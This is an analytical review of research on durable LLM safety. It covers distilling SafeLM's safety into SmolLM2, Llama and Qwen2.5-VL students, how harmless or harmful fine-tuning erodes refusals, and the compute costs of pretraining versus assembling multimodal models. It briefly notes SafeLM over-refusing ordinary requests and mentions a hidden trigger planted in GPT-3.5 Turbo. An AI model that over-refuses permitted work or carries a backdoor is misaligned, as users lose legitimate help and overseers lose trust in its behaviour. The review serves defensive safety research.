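Here $\ell_{\text{util}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on example conversations. The researchers describe this term as preserving utility, but its data includes two safety datasets, so every distilled student also had conventional safety training. When they removed the term for one of the larger students, the model became less capable and lost more of its safety in later fine-tuning.

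### Transfer to a model of the same size

The first student was SmolLM2, a small open model with the same design as SafeLM. The researchers fine-tuned each finished model on GSM8K's mathematics problems and measured the ASR before and after, averaged over four sets of harmful requests. They measured capability before this fine-tuning, as average accuracy on four standard tests.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after mathematics | Capability |
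|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2 with safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2 distilled on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| SmolLM2 distilled on-policy from a post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2 distilled off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |

After the mathematics stage, the on-policy student's ASR was 9 points lower than the ordinary model's, which closed about two thirds of the gap to SafeLM. The improvement appeared on all four sets of requests, and the student lost no measurable capability.

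The last two rows are controls. One student learned on-policy from a teacher whose safety came only from post-training, and it ended up slightly worse than the model with no distillation, so on-policy training doesn't make safety durable by itself. The other student learned off-policy from SafeLM. It looked almost perfectly safe before the mathematics stage but then lost its safety as badly as the first control, so having SafeLM as the teacher wasn't enough either.

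The second control changes two things at once, because the off-policy student trained on the teacher's text and used the forward KL. The experiment shows that only the on-policy recipe works of the two, but not how much of the difference comes from whose text the student trained on.

Shang and colleagues also took places partway through harmful text where the original SmolLM2 would write a harmful word, and measured how much each kind of training lowered that word's probability. On-policy distillation lowered it nearly as much as safety pretraining had, while ordinary safety post-training barely changed it. This fits the idea that the student's safety extends beyond its opening words. However, the published chart shows only five words, chosen because both the student and SafeLM suppress them strongly.

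SafeLM's safety text is public, so a developer could train SmolLM2 on it directly in a late stage, without a teacher. Nobody has compared this with distillation on the same model. Distillation may well do better, because in *Safety Mid-Training* the same kind of text gave Qwen3 models no protection after general SFT. The distillation researchers also report no test of over-refusal. SafeLM declined some ordinary requests in Li and colleagues' tests, and a student that imitates it could learn to do the same.

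These rates depend heavily on the test, so the comparisons within the table are more informative than the rates themselves. The version of SafeLM in the table is *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, which its developers publish under the name locuslab. Its model card gives a checkpoint name that mentions rewriting, refusals and moral education but not the harmfulness tag. Maini and colleagues measured an ASR of 20.0% for a model with that mixture after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 0.80% here. The fine-tuning settings were probably gentler this time.

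### Students with a different tokenizer

SafeLM and SmolLM2 divide text into tokens the same way, so the teacher's probabilities line up with the student's. Meta's Llama models divide it differently. In one refusal, SafeLM's tokenizer treats "ammonium" as a single token and Llama's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". If a program pairs tokens by position, every pair after that word compares different pieces of text.

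An older method called ULD pairs tokens this way and sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest before comparing them. Sorting removes the need to match the two vocabularies, but it discards which token each probability belongs to. The comparison would show no difference between a student that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1 and a teacher with those numbers swapped.

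Shang and colleagues mainly used a newer method, GOLD, which first groups the student's and teacher's tokens so that each pair of groups covers the same text, then multiplies the token probabilities within each group. If the student gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" 0.8, the whole word gets 0.4, which GOLD can compare with the teacher's probability for "ammonium". GOLD directly compares tokens that exist in both vocabularies and uses the sorted comparison only for the rest.

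| Student and training | ASR before | ASR after mathematics | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, safety post-training | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.29% |
| Llama 3B, distilled with ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% | 49.12% |
| Llama 3B, distilled with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.10% |
| Llama 8B, safety post-training | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.08% |
| Llama 8B, distilled with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.51% |

Distillation with GOLD from a 1.7B teacher made larger Llama students safer after fine-tuning. It closed about 40% of the gap to SafeLM for the 3B student and 30% for the 8B student, a smaller benefit than for SmolLM2. The cause of the weaker transfer is unclear because the Llama students differ from SafeLM in family, size and tokenizer. For the 3B student, ULD worked less well than ordinary safety training.

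The 8B model's average improvement of 4.8 points is less solid than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one set of requests, TDC, where the ASR was 10% instead of 28%. TDC scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests that the set has about 50 requests, so the difference may amount to nine answers. The two 8B models were about equal on HarmBench, and the distilled one was slightly less safe on JailbreakBench. The 3B student improved on all four sets, though only barely on JailbreakBench.

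### When the new data is harmful

These results all come from fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. To test the effect of harmful data, the researchers replaced part of the mathematics set with harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset, then tested the SmolLM2 models on 500 other harmful questions from the same dataset. A different classifier judged the answers, so the rates are higher than before even without harmful training data.

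With mathematics alone, the distilled student's ASR was 21.4%, compared with 38.4% for the model with ordinary safety post-training. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the gap narrowed, with ASRs of 51.0% and 57.4%. When a fifth or more was harmful, the two models performed about the same. SafeLM itself was still far safer, with an ASR of 23.2% at a fifth and 40.8% at two fifths.

So the student acquired SafeLM's resistance to accidents much better than its resistance to deliberate attacks. That may be good enough for a provider that screens its customers' data, since little harmful material should get through. It helps a developer who publishes the weights much less, because an attacker can make the whole dataset harmful.

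### Safety for images from a teacher that can't see

SafeLM was also a useful teacher for a vision-language model, even though it handles only text. The student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B after safety tuning on VLGuard, a dataset of harmful and harmless image questions. During distillation, the student answered text prompts and SafeLM corrected it as before. At the same time, the student trained on VLGuard and general questions about images. The image encoder stayed frozen. The later fine-tuning used ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many with pictures.

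| Model | ASR before | ASR after ScienceQA | Accuracy on TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.96% | 46.83% | 75.50% |
| With VLGuard | 0% | 33.26% | 64.56% |
| With VLGuard and distillation | 0% | 8.82% | 74.50% |

In the toy model's terms of partial reversal, fine-tuning on science questions undid about 69% of the safety gained from VLGuard alone and 18% of the gain from VLGuard with distillation. This is consistent with earlier experiments in which text-only safety training hardly helped with images, because here VLGuard taught the refusals about images and distillation seems to have made those refusals last longer.

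SafeLM's contribution is uncertain because the distilled student trained more on VLGuard than the comparison model did, and also trained on ordinary image questions. Those questions probably explain why the student kept its score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, and they could also have made its safety more durable. A fair control would give the comparison model the same extra data without the teacher. The harmful requests in the test also came from VLGuard, so the results might be worse on other kinds of harmful images.

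### Copying a gap in knowledge

Shang and colleagues then replaced SafeLM as the teacher with one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which had little knowledge of biological weapons. The student was Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chat model that has some of the relevant biology knowledge, and the prompts came from a collection of biology text. A teacher that lacks the next fact in a passage spreads its probability over many continuations, and a student that imitates it should become equally uncertain.

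The comparison model was a copy of Zephyr that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal states on hazardous text. The first two columns show accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where lower is better and guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.63% | 25.19% | 42.19% |
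| Zephyr with RMU | 28.07% | 36.25% | 56.94% |
| Zephyr distilled from the filtered teacher | 31.32% | 31.97% | 51.43% |

RMU removed more knowledge at first, but much of it came back after training on school mathematics, mostly within the first pass through the data. The distilled student began with a higher score and hardly changed. That is a good sign for durability, but the evidence has two large gaps. The researchers give no score for Zephyr before any unlearning, so it's hard to tell how much distillation removed. They also fine-tuned only on mathematics. Zephyr once had this biology knowledge, and retraining it on biology papers, as *Deep Ignorance* did with its own models, might bring the knowledge back quickly.

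The student also lost more capability than the SafeLM students did. Its accuracy on mathematics was 17.89%, compared with 32.45% for the RMU version. The filtered teacher scored only 10.61%, so the student may have acquired some of the teacher's weakness in mathematics along with its lack of biology knowledge.

### Why SafeLM scores so low

Distillation looks attractive partly because SafeLM is much less capable than SmolLM2, scoring 27.42% against 48.00%. A student that gained SafeLM's safety without the loss in capability would clearly be better than SafeLM. Shang and colleagues present the gap as a possible effect of safety pretraining, but the two models also had very different amounts of training.

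The base model of locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B* was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model card. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) report training *SmolLM2* on about 11 trillion, roughly 18 times as many. The gap could therefore come from shorter pretraining and have nothing to do with safety.

Maini and colleagues' models trained on ordinary text and on safety text shared a design and training setup, so comparing them can separate the two explanations. The table compares their scores with those from the distillation study on the four tests that study used. The averages in the two middle rows are calculated from the published scores.

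| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, distillation study | 26.6% | 21.1% | 5.3% | 56.7% | 27.4% |
| Safety text, same setup | 28.8% | 20.0% | 4.7% | 60.6% | 28.5% |
| Ordinary text, same setup | 27.4% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 27.7% |
| SmolLM2 with safety post-training | 49.6% | 45.8% | 31.8% | 64.9% | 48.0% |

The model trained on ordinary text was no more capable than the one trained on safety text, and both were about 20 points behind SmolLM2. Safety text therefore can't explain much of the gap, at least at this size and length of training.

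SmolLM2's own test results during pretraining also suggest this. Ben Allal and colleagues tested it at the end of each of its four pretraining stages. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it did better than chance at picking the letter of the right answer only after the second stage, which ended at 8 trillion tokens. Its average on mathematics tests was 3.2 after 6 trillion tokens, 7.3 after 10 trillion and 22.1 after 11 trillion. The last increase came when the team added its best mathematics data, including a small amount based on GSM8K's training problems. A model whose training stopped at 600 billion tokens would probably do badly on both kinds of test, whatever safety material its training data included.

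The choice of tests also makes the gap look bigger. MMLU and CommonsenseQA ask the model to pick one of several options, and SafeLM scores almost exactly what guessing would give. That can mean a model hasn't learned to answer in this format, even if it knows some of the material. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model trained on safety text scored 76.3% and SmolLM2 scored 77.6%. On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, the scores were 40.2% and 42.2%. The two teams used different test software, so small differences mean little, but neither test shows a 20-point gap.

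The timing study by Sam and colleagues provides another check on whether the rewritten pages and refusals reduced capability. If they did, the model that read only safe text should have done better than the other three. It scored 4.9% on GSM8K, the lowest of the four, and 21.6% on CommonsenseQA, in the middle of a range from 19.7% to 22.9%. Its average over seven tests was 36.1%, compared with 37.2% for the model that had safety data from the start.

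Most of that one-point difference comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the model with safety data throughout scored 12.7% and the model without it scored 6.0%. Perhaps the rewritten pages restored facts that the safe-only text lacked. The difference may also be chance, since the researchers report no repeated pretraining runs for these scores. Either way, the variation within the study is much smaller than the gap between SafeLM and SmolLM2.

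The capability behind the distilled student's 48.20% comes from SmolLM2's much longer pretraining, and distillation preserved it. A version of SafeLM trained on 11 trillion tokens might be just as capable, though nobody has trained one. The difference in training length also makes the safety comparison between SafeLM and SmolLM2 less reliable, since a longer-trained model may gain or lose refusals differently. This difference doesn't affect comparisons among the SmolLM2 students, which all started from the same pretrained model.

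## The cost of training from scratch or starting from pretrained parts

Shang and colleagues copied SafeLM's safety into other models because they consider it "prohibitively expensive" to pretrain every model for safety. The cost depends on how much of the training sequence a developer has to repeat, and a standard formula gives a fair estimate of the cost.

### Six operations per weight and token

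Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition. To predict a token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards from the error. It spends two more operations per weight on passing the error back to earlier layers, and another two on working out how to change the weight itself.

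The models that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about well-behaved AI had 6.9 billion weights and saw 550 billion tokens before post-training:

$$6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (550\times10^{9}) \approx 2.3\times10^{22}$$

The team reports that each model took about 20,000 H100-hours, including post-training. An H100-hour is one hour of work by one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI training. Each model would take a little over three days on the team's cluster of 256 chips and cost about $35,000 at the $1.75 per H100-hour they assume.

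Their chips averaged about 449 trillion operations per second. At that speed the formula predicts only 14,000 hours, and post-training explains little of the difference. Attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, probably explains part of the rest. The formula leaves out this work, which grows with the length of the text, and the midtraining texts were up to eight times as long as the pretraining ones.

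The reported total still allows a rough price for each place where a developer could add safety text:

| Part of training to run or repeat | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 550 billion | 20,000 (reported) | $35,000 |
| Midtraining | 50 billion | about 1,800 | about $3,200 |
| A final stage before SFT | 1 billion | about 36 | about $64 |
| SFT | 4 billion | about 145 | about $250 |

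Only the first row is a reported figure. The other rows are estimates that divide this figure in proportion to the number of tokens. The midtraining estimate is probably low because midtraining uses longer texts.

A developer who changes the base model also has to repeat post-training. SFT adds about 145 hours. DPO took Tice and colleagues five hours on six B200s, a newer chip, after they made it nine times faster by cutting the maximum text length to a quarter of OLMo 3's. If the developer adds the safety text only in the short final stage, post-training therefore takes several times as much compute as training on that text. The two together still take about 1% of the compute of the full run, and on the two-choice test this late start gave most of the benefit of using the documents throughout.

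The difference grows with more pretraining. At the same rate, training a 7-billion-weight model on OLMo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 220,000 H100-hours, or $380,000, while adding a billion tokens at the end would still take about 36 H100-hours. But a small amount of late safety text did almost nothing for an OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, so a heavily pretrained model may need a longer final stage.

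### Making the data, and running the experiment again

These estimates leave out evaluation, failed runs and generating synthetic documents. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, because the model isn't being trained. A model with 32 billion weights would need about $3\times10^{19}$ operations to generate the 500 million tokens of documents in the final stage, compared with about $4\times10^{19}$ for training on the whole stage. Generating the documents probably cost more in practice, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it and some of the documents came from reasoning models.

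Preparing SafeLM's data may have taken more compute than training the model. With 1.7 billion weights and 600 billion tokens, training took about $6\times10^{21}$ operations, or about 5,400 H100-hours at the rate above. An 8-billion-weight model rewrote more than 100 billion tokens of web pages for the training data, adding at least a quarter as many operations. A classifier with 7 billion weights also rated the pages. If it read 600 billion tokens in full, that took about $8\times10^{21}$ operations. The two-step filter in *Deep Ignorance* avoided most of this computation, using under 1% of the training compute.

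Developers can share the cost of data, though. SafeLM's text is public, so the next team could skip the rating and rewriting. Training a model like SafeLM on 11 trillion tokens, the amount used for SmolLM2, would then take roughly 99,000 H100-hours, or about $170,000. This would test whether a model can have both safety pretraining and SmolLM2's abilities.

The cost of repeating training runs is harder to share. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. Comparing two kinds of pretraining text, with three runs of each, would cost about $210,000 at their cost per run. This helps explain why so many pretraining results in this field come from single runs.

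### Assembling a multimodal model

For models that accept images, starting from pretrained parts takes far less compute than training from scratch. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaVA-1.5 took about 6 hours of feature alignment and 20 hours of visual instruction tuning on eight A100s, or about 208 A100-hours in total. The A100 is an older and slower chip than the H100.

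The figure covers only assembling LLaVA from pretrained parts. The 13-billion-weight version uses Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which was pretrained on about four times as many tokens as Tice and colleagues' models. In proportion, pretraining Llama 2 at that size would take around 150,000 H100-hours. LLaVA took little compute because Meta had already pretrained Llama 2 and OpenAI had already trained the image encoder.

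Freezing part of a model removes only some of the computation needed to train it. In feature alignment the backbone is frozen, so training skips the two operations per weight that would update it. But the error signal still has to pass through the backbone to reach the connector, so four of the six operations remain. The image encoder needs only two, because it comes before the connector and the error signal doesn't have to pass through it.

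The same problem appears in *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026), which reports adding new kinds of input to a frozen 30-billion-weight model. Adding point clouds, which describe three-dimensional shapes, took about 1 hour on 8 AMD chips in the first stage and about 6 hours on 64 in the second. Most of the second stage was spent running the frozen model.

Other recent runs otherwise needed about as much compute as LLaVA's. *V-GIFT* (2026) reports that LLaVA-style instruction tuning of a Qwen backbone with 7 billion weights takes about 12 hours on four H100s, or 48 H100-hours. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) used twice as many examples on backbones of 7 and 8 billion weights and needed 192 and 288 A100-hours. Reinforcement learning takes more compute than V-GIFT's instruction tuning. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that one run on a finished vision-language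 model with 7 or 8 billion weights took 240 to 288 hours on H200s.

### Training on images and text from the start

The alternative is to train one model from scratch on images and text together. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models this way, mostly with 0.3 to 4 billion weights. Some used late fusion, in which images pass through a separate encoder first, as in LLaVA. Others used early fusion, in which patches of the image go almost directly into the language model. For late fusion the cost formula needs a second term:

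$$C \approx 6\,(N_v D_v + N D)$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of weights in the image encoder and $D_v$ is the number of image tokens it processes. With the same compute, the two designs reached about the same loss, and early fusion did slightly better at small sizes.

All of these models started from random weights, so the result compares two designs. It doesn't measure the benefit of starting from a model that somebody else has trained, so it isn't evidence that pretrained parts have no advantage.

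Shukor and colleagues tested that benefit separately, using DCLM-1B, a text model that had already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. On image captions, a model trained from scratch caught up with one that started from DCLM-1B after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. On text, and on documents that mix text with images, catching up could take up to 1 trillion. They conclude that training from scratch could be more efficient, which is right if the developer would otherwise have to pretrain the text model too. For a developer who can download DCLM-1B for free, training from scratch takes more compute.

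Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaViL*, found a larger advantage for pretrained parts. Their model trained from scratch needed over ten times as much data to reach a loss similar to that of a model started from InternLM2-Base, and it still wrote worse captions. They trained on noisy image captions, from which a model learns little about language, whereas Shukor and colleagues' data included ordinary text and long documents. This difference in data probably explains much of the disagreement.

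Shukor and colleagues trained early-fusion models on a modest budget. Each had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which I estimate took 2,400 H100-hours. After tuning on LLaVA's instruction data, the ordinary version scored 69.3% on a test of questions about photographs and 28.1% on reading text in images. The 7-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5 had scored 78.5% and 58.2%. The comparison favors LLaVA, which was larger and used sharper images, but these are the options a developer with a small budget has to compare.

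For a developer who is going to pretrain anyway, adding images is much less of a burden. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal ones. They then estimated how much more compute a multimodal model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model:

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute |
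|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 9.8% |
| 30 | 16.9% |

If these ratios hold for a run of 20,000 hours, images would add about 900 to 3,400 hours. The estimates come from fitted curves, and reaching them may require a different model size. They also cover only the text side, so they don't show how much training a model needs to be good with images. Wu and colleagues still describe assembling models from pretrained parts as the dominant approach.

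A multimodal model described as "native" may have been trained from scratch or built from pretrained parts. Shukor and colleagues use the word only for models trained from scratch. Tian and colleagues use it for any model whose vision and language parts train together, and their own native model starts from a pretrained language model. So a model that its developer calls natively multimodal may have inherited a text model's weights, along with whatever that model had learned about safety.

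### What each route means for safety

A developer who starts from pretrained parts inherits what those parts have learned. If the backbone is a chat model, it already refuses some harmful requests, though visual training may weaken those refusals, as it did for LLaVA. The backbone may also bring dangerous knowledge and perhaps a hidden trigger of the kind that Qi and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the image encoder stays frozen, as CLIP does in LLaVA, it will keep passing its errors to the backbone, whatever safety data the developer uses later.

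Missing data also limits what the developer can repair. *Generate, but Verify* could rebuild LLaVA's instruction-tuning stage with its own changes because the data is public. The data for Qwen2.5-VL was unavailable, so the paper could only fine-tune the released model further. For the same reason, a developer can add safety examples to that model in a new stage at the end, but not in the original instruction tuning, where they might have prevented the damage.

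Training from scratch removes these limits. The developer chooses all the data and can combine images with safety text from the first token, so no stage has to introduce images to a model whose safety training covered only words. But 550 billion tokens are too many for people to read, so the developer has to check them with classifiers, which make mistakes. A model trained from scratch also starts with no refusals, and later stages can erode whatever safety it gains, just as they can in an assembled model.

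It is unknown whether one route produces safer models than the other. No published experiment appears to have trained one multimodal model from scratch, assembled another from pretrained parts with comparable data, size and safety training, and then compared their refusals. Shukor and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues measured loss and ability instead.

*SafeBench* (2024) comes closest to comparing the two routes, but it covers only models assembled from pretrained parts. It compared six groups of these models with their backbones and found that most of the backbones were safer. Three backbones, InternLM2-20B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, seemed about equally safe, yet the vision-language models built on them differed strikingly in safety. Backbone safety alone therefore didn't determine how safe the assembled model was, and the way each developer added vision probably mattered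 a lot, so results from a single assembled model may not hold for the whole route.

*UniSAFE* (2026) tested finished models that can produce images as well as text. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 8.1% of the time when it answered in text and 33.0% of the time when it answered with an image. The models in the study differ in data, size and construction, so nobody can attribute such gaps to whether a model was trained from scratch or started from pretrained parts.

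A small controlled experiment looks affordable. It would need four models, two trained from scratch and two assembled from pretrained parts, with one of each pair trained on safety text. If each model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, including the text pretraining of the assembled ones, the four would take about 9,500 H100-hours, or $17,000 at Tice and colleagues' price. Post-training and data would cost extra. The results might not hold for large models, but they would be better than none.

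### Three developers

Suppose three developers each want an assistant with about 7 billion weights that accepts images, and each expects customers to fine-tune it on harmless data. The first does its own pretraining, the second downloads an open base model, and the third downloads a finished chat model. The table gives the rough number of H100-hours that each safety measure adds to the developer's planned training.

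| | Owns its pretraining | Starts from a base model | Starts from a chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training | about 20,000 | about 190 | about 50 |
| Filter out dangerous knowledge | about 170 | only by choosing a filtered base | only by choosing a filtered model |
| Safety text throughout | about 200 | no | no |
| Safety text in midtraining | about 20 | about 1,800 | no |
| Safety text in a final stage | about 36 | about 36 | no, unless it repeats post-training |
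| Safety data with images, used last | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

Planned training means SFT and visual instruction tuning for the second developer, and only visual instruction tuning for the third. DPO would add about 30 B200-hours for the second developer. The filter estimate uses the share of compute reported in *Deep Ignorance*, and the figures for safety text use the amounts that Tice and colleagues trained their models on. None of these figures includes making the data.

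For the first developer, adding safety text throughout takes about 1% of a run that will happen anyway, so it isn't "prohibitively expensive" in this case. Switching to a better mixture afterwards, however, takes another 20,000 hours. A sensible plan is to try mixtures in the short final stage first. Each trial with its post-training takes roughly 200 hours, so nearly a hundred trials would take as many hours as one full run. The developer can then use the best mixture throughout the next pretraining run. This plan assumes that late trials predict what the same text does when it is present throughout, which is plausible but uncertain, since the two gave different results after post-training.

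If the first developer is going to publish the weights, it should also filter its training data. It is the only one of the three developers that can decide which knowledge the model lacks, and filtering is the measure least affected by harmless fine-tuning. It could also train on images from the start, using perhaps 5% to 17% more compute, but I wouldn't recommend that for safety alone until somebody has run the comparison.

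The second developer should start by choosing its base model carefully. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models and SafeLM are public but much less capable than the best open models of their size, so most developers will pick something else and accept the knowledge in it. The final stage is then the obvious place to begin safety training, because repeating midtraining costs about fifty times as much, requires a checkpoint from before midtraining, and did worse after post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

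This developer also controls SFT, which matters because several kinds of safety text lost their effect when the SFT that followed contained no safety data. The developer can mix refusals with ordinary instructions in the same stage, then include safety examples with images when it adds vision. It could also distill from SafeLM, a small teacher whose training someone else has already paid for.

The third developer has the fewest options, but they take little compute. V-GIFT's figure of 48 H100-hours is for about 665,000 examples. At that rate, one pass through the 3,000 question-and-answer pairs in VLGuard, mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples to limit over-refusal, would take about half an hour on one H100.

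This kind of late training can also work when the new model does something its backbone never did. *HazardArena* (2026) added refusals to the last fine-tuning of two models that control robots. Success at dangerous tasks fell from 22% to 1% in one model and from 33% to 4% in the other, while success at safe tasks stayed at about 25% and 36%. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because both models failed at most tasks even without the refusals.

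The third developer can't easily provide safety that survives customers' fine-tuning. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on about 7,000 school mathematics problems took 2 hours on a single H100, or about $3.50 at the price used here. The same kind of harmless stage weakened refusals in SmolLM2. If the developer keeps the weights, it can test each customer's model and repair it, for example with a cheap patch like TRACE's. If it publishes the weights, customers have to repair their models themselves.

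In that case the third developer should check whether the base version of its chat model is public. Starting where the second developer does would add about 180 H100-hours for the final stage and SFT, plus 30 B200-hours for DPO, which comes to a few hundred dollars at this size. Good instruction data is harder to get, because many developers don't publish theirs, though OLMo 3's do. Without it, the third developer would replace a well-trained assistant with a worse one whose safety might last longer.
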